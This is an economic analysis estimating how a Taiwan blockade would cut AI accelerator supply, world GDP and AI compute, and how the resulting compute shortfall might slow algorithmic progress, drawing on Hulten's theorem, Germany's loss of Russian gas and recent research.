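The economist Charles Hulten published the rule in 1978. For a small shock, the percentage fall in GDP is roughly the industry's sales divided by GDP, times the percentage fall in its productivity, meaning how much it produces from given inputs. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, write it as

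d log Y / d log Aᵢ = λᵢ = pᵢyᵢ / GDP,

where Y is total output, Aᵢ is the productivity of industry i, and pᵢyᵢ is its price times its quantity, or in other words its sales. Small changes in a logarithm are percentage changes. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives a simple case: if a technology accounts for a fifth of all spending and its productivity drops by a tenth, total output falls by a fiftieth.

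The rule uses sales instead of value added because an industry that becomes less productive needs more purchased inputs, as well as more labor, to make the same output. If the kayak maker with $1 million in sales needs 1 percent more of everything to build the same kayaks, its costs rise by about $10,000, or 1 percent of its sales.

The theorem holds for an efficient economy, in which firms compete, prices balance supply and demand in every market, and resources already go where they are worth most. Moving a few workers or machines around in such an economy brings almost no further gain or loss, so only the direct cost counts. The economy also needs time to adjust, and *Supply Chain Disruptions* treats the theorem as a description of the long run, after workers have moved to make up part of the shortfall. In the short run, according to *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026),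 firms can't adjust fully and some default on their debts, so the loss can be much larger than the theorem implies. The paper gives semiconductors as an example.

### If Nvidia's sales disappeared

In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centers, according to the news agency Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. At that pace, its data center sales would be roughly $430 billion a year, or about 0.4 percent of the roughly $110 trillion world GDP implied by Bloomberg's figures.

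Under Hulten's rule, losing all of them would reduce world GDP by about 0.4 percent, or seven weeks of growth at 3 percent a year. The same loss would also remove most of the world's new AI accelerators.

Simple accounting gives the same number. An accelerator in a data center is an investment good, and its price covers the value that everyone along the supply chain added. If everyone in that chain sat idle, the missing chips would directly reduce GDP by their full price of $430 billion.

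The example ignores the accelerators that Google and other companies design, and the buildings and power equipment that nobody would buy for a data center without chips. The theorem also assumes that competition keeps prices close to costs, whereas Nvidia kept more than half of its revenue as profit. Most importantly, a total loss is too large a shock for the theorem. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula gives no sensible answer. Even in an economy where each product's share of spending never changes, losing 95 percent of these accelerators would reduce GDP by about 1.2 percent.

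### Large shocks to things that are hard to replace

Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with the electricity industry. Each has sales of roughly 4 percent of American GDP, so Hulten's theorem implies that equal negative shocks to the two would reduce GDP by the same amount. But people could shop elsewhere if Walmart closed, while very little works without electricity.

When buyers can't replace an input, its price rises by a larger proportion than its quantity falls. Its share of spending therefore grows as the shortage gets worse, and each further loss costs more than the one before. Baqaee and Farhi show that a better approximation uses the average of the share before the shock and the share after it:

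Δ log Y ≈ ½ (λ before + λ after) × Δ log A.

During the oil shocks of the 1970s, spending on crude oil rose from 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6 percent in 1979, and supply fell an estimated 13 percent relative to trend. Multiplying that 13 percent by oil's original share of GDP gives a loss of 0.23 percent of world output. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7 percent, gives 0.61 percent, almost three times as much.

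The same formula gives a rough estimate of the GDP loss from a shortage of accelerators. Suppose a blockade cut the supply by 60 percent, as Bloomberg assumes for advanced electronics, and the price rose tenfold. Spending on accelerators would quadruple to about 1.6 percent of world GDP, and the loss would be about 0.9 percent of GDP. For the loss to reach 5 percent, the price would have to rise more than sixtyfold, and buyers would have to spend over $11 trillion a year on fewer than half as many chips. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) recommend this kind of check for any forecast of the damage from losing an import, because a huge GDP loss requires a huge rise in spending on that import.

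A shortage of accelerators alone would therefore probably reduce world GDP by roughly 1 percent in the first year. That is more than Hulten's theorem implies, but still small compared with the loss of most new AI hardware.

Bloomberg's analysts already allow for much of Baqaee and Farhi's objection, because they use the golden screw assumption instead of sales shares. This makes their estimate much larger. An older Semiconductor Industry Association estimate put a year of lost Taiwanese chip revenue at $42 billion. Even if that revenue has grown fivefold since, it is about 0.2 percent of world GDP. Bloomberg estimates that a blockade would cost 5.3 percent of world GDP, largely because of the chip shortage.

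But they make this allowance only for manufacturers, so the objection still applies to AI developers and everyone else who needs the finished hardware.

### Germany without Russian gas

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to a test of the assumption that output falls in proportion to a missing input. Germany had been getting 55 percent of its natural gas from Russia, and economists argued over what would happen if the gas stopped. In *What if?*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues forecast that a 30 percent shortfall in gas would reduce Germany's GDP by 0.5 to 3 percent. In *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports*, Krebs (2022) put the loss at 3.2 to 8 percent, and some studies funded by trade unions and business groups went as high as 12 percent. The head of BASF, the world's largest chemical producer, warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War.

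Much of the disagreement was about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with others. At an elasticity of zero they can't replace it at all, and output falls in proportion to the missing input. At one, they replace it so easily that its share of spending stays constant. Moll and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of the German economy. If other inputs stay the same and g is the fraction of the gas that remains, output as a fraction of its old level is

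Y = [α g^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where σ is the elasticity and α is the share of gas in the economy, about 1 percent. Working this through for cuts of different sizes gives the following losses of output.

| Elasticity | 20% less gas | 30% less gas | 60% less gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

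Moll and colleagues emphasize how much even a little substitution helps. With 20 percent less gas, raising the elasticity of substitution from zero to 0.05 reduces the loss of output from 20 percent to 2.7 percent. But this benefit mostly disappears when the gas supply falls by as much as 60 percent, because the easy replacements run out.

Russia reduced the flow through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped it at the end of August. Germany's gas consumption fell by about 20 percent, with industry using 26 percent less and households 17 percent less. GDP still grew by nearly 2 percent in 2022, although it shrank slightly in the last quarter and again in the first quarter of 2023. Companies bought gas from other countries, switched some furnaces to oil, and imported products such as ammonia that take a lot of gas to make.

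The test is imperfect because nobody knows how fast Germany would have grown with Russian gas, and the shortfall was smaller than the 30 percent assumed in the forecast. Moll and Schularick were also judging a forecast they had helped to write. Still, the forecasts of a 12 percent loss could be right only if Germany would otherwise have grown by around 12 percent, which is absurd. Fixed proportions were a bad description of the German economy as a whole.

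Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that the modest forecast was right but adds that good policy was key, because such models assume that governments leave prices and incentives intact. He also says that losing gas may have been a major shock for BASF but not for the economy as a whole. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by as much as 20 percent, while total industrial production declined only slightly.

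Moll and colleagues point out that an economy can adapt even when individual plants can't, because customers turn to other producers and products. German GDP in late 2022 reflected almost none of the damage to the chemical industry. Frontier AI is in BASF's position, with far less room to adjust than a whole economy, because it is a handful of companies that all depend on the same kind of chip. Gas was also only about 1 percent of the German economy, whereas compute is more than half of spending at leading AI companies.

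### Are accelerators easier to replace than gas?

In most respects, new accelerators are harder to replace than Russian gas. Norwegian or American gas burns just as well, and Germany could get some of it through terminals in the Netherlands. An AI company that switched from Nvidia's accelerators to Google's would still depend on TSMC for the logic dies.

Germany was also a single country buying from a world market, so it could import more gas, or import goods made with gas elsewhere. A Taiwan crisis would reduce the supply of accelerators for the whole world. One country could outbid the others, but the world as a whole would have nowhere else to import from.

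In any shortage, people find more substitutes the longer they have to look. Germany replaced much of its Russian gas within a year, but a new chip factory can take more than five years to start operating.

On the other hand, an accelerator works for years, whereas gas is used up when it is burned. If new accelerators stopped arriving, AI companies would still have the computing power they already had. They could also move chips from less valuable work to training, much as German households turned down their thermostats. Most of the economy could get through a year without better AI far more easily than a winter without heating.

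The first-year cost to the world economy would therefore be small, but the harm to AI developers would grow as they fell further short of their planned compute.

### What one year of GDP leaves out

GDP for the year of a war doesn't include the output lost in later years because research was delayed. Suppose that better AI models would have raised world GDP by 1 percent from 2030, and that a war in 2028 delayed them by a year. The world would lose more than $1 trillion of output in 2030, and none of that loss would appear in GDP for 2028.

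The GDP figures for 2028 might not even show that the research had gone badly. When a company does research for its own use, national accountants generally value it at cost. A training run that produces a much better model therefore adds no more to GDP than an equally expensive one that fails.

GDP also captures improvements in quality poorly. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion of GDP in 2025, less than 1 percent of the national total. They find that quality-adjusted AI production grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, which they attribute to more data centers, more efficient hardware and, above all, better algorithms.

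At that rate, production multiplies at least 21-fold in a year. If a war stopped the growth completely for a year, users would have less than a twentieth of the quality-adjusted AI output they would otherwise have had. A chip shortage alone wouldn't stop it completely, since researchers could go on improving algorithms. The loss in dollars would be far smaller, because the price of a given level of AI performance normally falls so quickly.

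Finally, GDP is a bad measure of how well AI companies use the chips they already have. A developer short of compute could use its chips to serve paying customers, which would protect its revenue but slow its research. Or it could turn customers away and train its next model on schedule, giving up sales for faster progress.

### Kokotajlo's case against GDP as a measure of AI progress

Forecasters disagreed about the link between AI and GDP long before anyone applied that link to Taiwan. Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Paul Christiano had proposed that the transition to very powerful AI would count as a slow takeoff, or a relatively gradual one, if world output doubled within four years before it first doubled within one. Kokotajlo argued against using growth in this way in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines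 and takeoff speeds* (2020).

He wrote that faster growth would be an effect of more capable AI and could come long after it. The first systems with a new ability tend to be very expensive to run. Companies then need time to design products around them and build factories, and a government might keep the best systems to itself. He compared predicting AI from GDP with using global temperature trends to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

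Kokotajlo was most concerned with a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thought it would probably come before growth accelerated, though he accepted that it could come years later. As a precedent, he pointed out that European powers already ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850.

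Christiano wasn't persuaded. In a later review of his own post, Kokotajlo reports Christiano's reply that companies will develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier technologies. They could therefore deploy a new system across the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived, and growth would accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano also objected to the historical precedent, and Kokotajlo says he takes that objection seriously. Britain's population was already growing more than twice as fast between 1500 and 1700 as in the previous five centuries, which is some evidence against the precedent.

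A later post, *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, adds a reason to side with Kokotajlo. If governments keep AI from transforming industries such as housing and medicine, as some people expect, very capable AI could exist for some time without making everybody rich.

If Christiano is right, rapid AI progress should soon lead to faster growth, and GDP would be a more useful signal than Kokotajlo allows. But Christiano's argument is about how quickly AI would affect the economy, and it gives no reason to expect AI progress to slow whenever GDP falls.

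## How much of the supply of AI chips depends on Taiwan

According to Bloomberg, Taiwan has 62 percent of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips. Its share is far higher for accelerators, and higher still for the packaging that turns a die into a working accelerator. A blockade could therefore cut the supply of AI chips by much more than the 60 percent Bloomberg assumes for advanced electronics in general.

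### Why the share is higher for accelerators

Published figures for Taiwan's share of chip production differ mostly because they measure different things. Bloomberg's 62 percent covers a broad class of chips, including the phone processors that Samsung makes in South Korea. Tung (2026), who represents Taiwan's government in Singapore, gives Taiwan more than 78 percent of the foundry market in *Taiwan at the Core*. Foundries make chips that other companies have designed, including many old and simple ones. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at about 90 percent.

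Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for the 3-to-5-nanometer processes used to make current AI accelerators. TSMC's share of the accelerators themselves is close to 100 percent, because it makes them for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

A few accelerator dies now come from outside Taiwan. In July 2026, TSMC's Arizona plant made some of its first dies for Nvidia's GB300 accelerator (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*), but TSMC still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging.

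### From the die to the server

In CoWoS packaging, TSMC sets the logic die and stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon covered in wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between the die and the memory. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that a single company does close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging that accelerators need.

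Akimitsu compares the stages of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities call anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, HBM 4,174 and cloud computing 1,410. The index measures concentration among companies and ignores where their factories are, so it can't show how much production a blockade of Taiwan would stop. A blockade would stop nearly all advanced packaging. TSMC is still adding packaging capacity in Taiwan, and *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the company's plants are turning the sugarcane fields around a small city into one of the world's largest packaging bases.

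ASE and Amkor also package and test AI chips, according to the Taipei Times's report on Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. But ASE is Taiwanese, and Epoch AI finds that TSMC controls essentially all CoWoS packaging capacity.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) depends much less on Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron, the third producer, is American. A blockade of Taiwan wouldn't close the Korean plants, although a wider war could stop ships from leaving Korean ports. But if TSMC's packaging plants stopped, manufacturers would have nowhere to package the memory with AI processors.

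The package sits on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the larger circuit board. Taiwan is one of several suppliers of substrates. In its assessment of the PC market, Bloomberg Intelligence expects that Japanese or South Korean suppliers could replace the substrates Intel buys from Taiwan, unless shipping problems and trade disputes with China held them back. Accelerators need larger substrates than PC processors do, and those would probably take longer to replace.

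Server assembly is the easiest stage to move. Two Taiwanese companies already have sites for it in Texas, Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in Dallas. The American supply chain for these servers starts and ends in the United States, but crucial packaging steps remain offshore, according to *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026).

### The scarcest stage sets the limit

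Epoch AI's component data indicates how much spare supply each stage has. Epoch AI estimated how many accelerators Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon produced, using financial filings and analysts' reports. It multiplied those numbers by the amount of silicon, packaging and memory each chip model requires, allowing for defective parts, and compared the results with estimates of world supply.

| Component | World supply for chips shipped in 2025 | Share used by the four designers |
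|---|---|---|
| 3-to-5-nanometer logic | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers | About 12% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000 to 625,000 wafers | Over 90% |
| HBM | About $31.6 billion | Over 90% |

These figures are estimates, because the chip designers and TSMC don't publish most of the underlying numbers. The data also leaves out Huawei and several smaller designers. In a later version, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the share of logic is about 11 percent, and the share of CoWoS falls to 80 to 85 percent after TSMC expanded its capacity.

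The four designers use about 12 percent of advanced wafers and about 90 percent of CoWoS packaging, so accelerators could gain much more from other products' wafers than from their packaging. If every other buyer gave up its share of both, the designers could have about eight times as many wafers as before, but only a tenth to a quarter more packaging.

TSMC can reallocate some of its logic capacity. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chairman, C.C. Wei, said the company was converting 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips and using its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines to support each other. Smartphones brought in 22 percent of TSMC's revenue that quarter, so a good deal of its output could in principle go to accelerators instead. But making fewer phone chips would free almost no CoWoS packaging capacity, because hardly anyone uses CoWoS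 for anything except AI.

Since an accelerator needs every component, the number that manufacturers can complete is

accelerators = min(logic, packaging, memory),

where each term is the number of accelerators that the supply of that component would allow.

Suppose that the world normally makes 100 AI accelerators a year, and that a blockade leaves a tenth of its 3-to-5-nanometer logic, a tenth of its advanced packaging and all of its HBM. In a normal year, accelerators use only 12 percent of the logic, so if they received every remaining wafer, there would be enough for about 83. There would be enough memory for 100 but enough packaging for 10, so manufacturers could complete only 10. Doubling the packaging would raise output to 20, but more logic would not increase it.

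The example understates how hard it would be to replace TSMC's logic capacity. Most of the logic capacity outside TSMC belongs to Samsung, and engineers would have to adapt and retest a design made for TSMC's process before Samsung could manufacture it.

A blockade could change which component limits the production of AI chips. Packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) then became the main constraint, and Epoch AI expects it to remain a constraint through 2027. During a blockade, the Korean memory plants could keep running while most of the world's packaging capacity sat idle, so the memory shortage could become a surplus within weeks.

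### What manufacturers could make without Taiwan in late 2026

TSMC's first Arizona plant does the most to reduce dependence on Taiwan for logic chips. According to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, the plant has made 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024, with about as few defects as the plants in Taiwan. Much of its output goes into products other than AI chips. Apple's executive chair, Tim Cook, said in December 2026 that the plant would have made more than 100 million Apple chips by the end of the year (Deutscher 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*).

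In an emergency, TSMC could switch some of those lines to accelerators, because Nvidia's current designs use TSMC's 4-nanometer processes. TSMC expects the whole Arizona campus to produce tens of thousands of wafers a month. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the four designers used roughly 33,000 wafers a month for the accelerators they produced in 2025. Arizona could eventually make enough dies for that many accelerators, but the dies couldn't be used until they were packaged.

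The rest of the Arizona project is at a much earlier stage.

| Site | Status in December 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC plant 1 (4 nm) | In volume production | – |
| TSMC plant 2 (3 nm) | Building complete, equipment due to arrive | Volume production in the second half of 2027 |
| TSMC plant 3 | Not yet equipped | Equipment from September 2027 |
| TSMC plant 4 | Early construction | None announced |
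| TSMC plant 5 | Ground broken on December 4, 2026 | No public production date |
| TSMC packaging plant 1 | Early construction | None announced |
| Amkor packaging, phase 2 | Announced | Construction from late 2027, completion expected by the end of 2029 |

Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, gives the schedule for equipment, and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the production date for the second plant. After a building is finished, the chipmaker still has to install its equipment, and it can then need up to a year to test the production lines and bring them up to speed, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025).

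Packaging in Arizona is further behind than logic. TSMC confirmed in April 2026 that it had started early construction of its first packaging plant there, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Amkor, an American packaging company, is developing its own campus nearby. TSMC has signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor to expand packaging in Arizona, and Nvidia is paying Amkor $1.5 billion in advance, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (2026). Customers have committed to more than the first phase's 33,000 square meters of factory space, so Amkor plans to add another 60,000, which it expects to finish building by the end of 2029.

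Packaging capacity can grow fast once a company knows how to build it. Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC increased its CoWoS output almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but it did so in Taiwan, with its own engineers and suppliers nearby. An emergency program elsewhere might produce results in two or three years, much sooner than a new chip process would, but too late to help in the first year of a blockade.

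Investment announcements can make American capacity sound further along than it is. TSMC has pledged $265 billion for Arizona, and the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts 12 planned facilities. The Phoenix Focal's *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab* (2026) reported that President Trump put the total at $365 billion at the December groundbreaking, but that TSMC confirmed the lower figure. In July, Wei said the schedule for the latest $100 billion of capacity would depend on the market.

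TSMC is also building 13 chip and packaging plants in Taiwan. The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to have around 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips once the company has finished all the plants it has announced. Most of the rest would presumably still be in Taiwan.

Samsung and Intel both make advanced logic chips and have their own packaging methods. They could help most with chips already designed for their factories, but today's leading accelerators aren't among them. A wider war might also affect Samsung's plants in South Korea.

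China's Huawei makes its Ascend accelerators through a manufacturing chain separate from TSMC's. They accounted for roughly 6 percent of the AI chips sold in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but probably a smaller share of computing power, since the best Nvidia chips are more powerful. Huawei's production would survive the loss of Taiwan, but American companies would be unlikely to get any of it during a war with China. Chinese producers also have trouble obtaining high-bandwidth memory. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before American export controls cut off most of that trade.

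A full blockade in late 2026 would probably leave the world outside China with no more than about a tenth of its normal supply of new accelerators. Companies other than TSMC do roughly a tenth of advanced packaging, but this estimate of the remaining supply may be too high because some of those companies also work in Taiwan.

### From missing deliveries to missing compute

If AI developers lost nine-tenths of their supply of new chips, they would still have their existing ones, so they would lose less than nine-tenths of their compute. The size of the shortfall depends on how fast their stock of chips would otherwise have grown.

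The AI Index estimates that the world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s (an accelerator from 2022 that researchers use as a unit). If the stock starts the year at 1 and would normally end it at 3.3, the year's new chips add 2.3 times the starting stock. If only a fraction f of them arrives, the stock at the end of the year is

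S = 1 + 2.3f,

and the shortfall against the baseline is 1 − S/3.3. With a tenth of the chips, the stock reaches 1.23 instead of 3.3, which is 63 percent below the baseline.

The last column below expresses each shortfall as a delay. On the normal path, the stock reaches 1.23 after two months, so a stock that takes a year to get there is about ten months behind.

| Share of new chips that arrives | Stock after one year | Shortfall | Delay in compute |
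|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 2.15 | 35% | 4 months |
| A third | 1.77 | 46% | 6 months |
| A tenth | 1.23 | 63% | 10 months |
| None | 1 | 70% | 12 months |

A third or a half of the new chips might arrive if China let some cargo through, or if the blockade began after the American packaging plants had opened. Even with half, the shortfall in compute would be more than six times Bloomberg's estimate of the GDP loss from a blockade.

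A three-month interruption does much less harm, but how much depends on when it happens. If chips normally arrived at an even rate, losing three months of deliveries would leave the stock at about 2.73, or 17 percent below the baseline. But deliveries grow during the year. If the stock grows at a steady percentage rate, the first three months add 0.35 and the last three add 0.85, so the shortfall at the end of the year is 11 percent if the first three months are lost and 26 percent if the last three are.

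Those figures assume that deliveries return immediately to the planned level. If the interruption also stopped TSMC from installing new equipment, production might restart from where it left off, with all later growth three months late. The shortfall at the end of the year would then be 26 percent, even if the interruption came at the start of the year.

A longer blockade would widen the gap. Without a blockade, the stock of chips would be almost 11 times its starting size after two years. If only a tenth of the new chips arrived in each year, the stock would be about twice its starting size, or 82 percent smaller than without a blockade.

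The loss also depends on how fast the installed stock would otherwise have grown. Epoch AI's figure for growth in quarterly chip sales is lower, at 2.5-fold a year. If the installed stock also grew at that rate, receiving a tenth of the new chips would leave it 54 percent below the baseline instead of 63 percent. Growth could be slower still if the HBM shortage held back production, and a blockade would then reduce compute by less because there would have been fewer new chips to lose.

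The model also omits chips already in transit. TSMC packages an accelerator about eight weeks before the finished product ships, so deliveries could continue for up to two months if the packaged chips had left Taiwan before the blockade began. Two months of normal deliveries followed by ten months at a tenth of the normal level would reduce the shortfall from 63 to 57 percent. Stockpiles at chip designers and server makers would reduce it a little more.

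This arithmetic leaves out chip retirements, which is a reasonable simplification for one year. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. In a shortage, owners would presumably keep old chips running for longer, although they might struggle to get spare parts for their servers.

Other omissions could make the loss larger. The model assumes that existing data centers keep working, that new ones have enough electricity, and that TSMC's factories survive undamaged and restart as soon as the blockade ends. It also treats the world's accelerators as a single pool. The companies that train frontier models own or rent only part of that pool, and their share could rise or fall during a crisis.

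## From fewer chips to slower AI progress

If a blockade let through only a tenth of the planned new chips, the world's AI compute would be 63 percent below plan after a year. AI progress wouldn't necessarily slow by 63 percent, because developers also improve their models by finding better algorithms. How much progress slows depends largely on whether researchers can keep finding better algorithms without more chips to test them on.

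### What AI companies do with their chips

The best-known use of compute is training a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks such as coding problems, and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. Developers also use compute to test new methods, generate and filter training data, and run AI agents that help with their research. Much of the rest goes to serving customers.

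The final training run can use a small part of an AI company's total compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s. If each H100 sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that many could do 10²⁶ operations in less than two days.

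The largest Claude models may be exceptions that used more, as Vladimir Nesov points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Even so, a leading lab that received no new chips could train another model as large as many of its current ones, but it would have trouble running all the experiments meant to make the next model better.

### Moving chips from customers to research

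A lab short of chips could divert some from serving customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish how they divide their compute. In their invented example, 64 percent goes to research that makes models more capable and 21 percent to serving customers. Safety and other research, monitoring for misuse and idle chips account for the remaining 15 percent.

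If that lab cut off every customer, its research compute would rise by a third. With compute growing 3.3-fold a year, the lab would normally gain that much in less than three months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a theoretical model of agreements to restrain AI, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. On that assumption, a third more compute would speed up research by about 15 percent.

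A lab that uses more of its compute to serve customers can divert more to research. Dean and Larsen also describe a company that has deliberately slowed its research, with 51 percent of its compute serving customers and 20 percent improving its models. If that company moved all of its customer compute to research, it could multiply its research compute by 3.5.

The lost revenue could be large. Suppose the first lab earns $40 billion a year and moves half of its customers' chips to research. If all customers pay the same for each hour of chip time, the lab loses $20 billion a year and gains 16 percent more research compute. It would lose less by cutting off free users and low-paying customers first. It could also raise prices for the remaining customers, because compute was scarce even without a blockade. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry couldn't buy enough to meet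 demand.

Revenue also pays for later compute (Todd 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. During a blockade, a lab could buy few new chips, but it would still have to pay for the data centers it rents and outbid others for the remaining chips.

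### How much progress comes from algorithms

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true if researchers need a lot of compute to discover better algorithms.

In some of Anthropic's data, models improved without better pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Radar Digital attributes the gains to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the gains may not have come from better methods alone.

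Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate algorithms from compute. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k log F + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. Any remaining improvement in the best models had to come from b.

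On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better algorithms contributed about 0.3 units of that, so a little over half of the progress would have continued even if training compute had stayed fixed. These algorithmic improvements reduced the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold a year.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because the estimate of k is based on three families of four models each. Plausible values range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, based on a 2024 study.

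### Whether better algorithms need more chips

A blockade could slow algorithmic progress in two ways. New algorithms might bring smaller gains if training runs stopped growing, and researchers with less compute for experiments might discover fewer of them.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that efficiency gains from better algorithms depend on scale. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well as before. Even after adding estimates from other studies, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at that scale.

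Most of the difference seems to come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. When the researchers extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against training data accounted for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured logarithmically.

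That extrapolation is long, since the paper's largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. A blockade would remove the extra benefit that new algorithms normally bring as training runs grow, but it wouldn't undo past gains, because labs would keep the chips that made those gains possible.

In the usual model, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works out an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while T is larger than A. If compute stops growing, capability levels off at T², however good the algorithms become. The paper also offers a more hopeful explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' result. Researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large models because they expected more compute, in which case they could look for different algorithms during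 a shortage.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect is real but probably small over short periods. In his made-up example, a company triples its training compute in a year and estimates that its algorithms became about three times as efficient. If it tested the new algorithms with the previous year's compute, it would find a 2.5-fold gain. The eleven-year record exaggerates the effect because it includes all the growth in compute over that period.

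The need for experiments could matter more. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, borrow an equation that economists use for the discovery of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

Here A is again the quality of algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments. A positive β means that proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. In the long run, algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute, so halving that growth rate halves the rate of algorithmic progress.

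Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, they forecast that agents will reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years.

The model leaves no room for human or AI researchers to make up for missing experiments by thinking harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that gives them some:

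software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If research compute were 63 percent below plan and labor were unchanged, this formula would make software progress 36 percent slower than planned. But AI agents now do part of that labor, and they run on the same scarce chips. If labor were also 63 percent below plan, progress would be 63 percent slower than planned.

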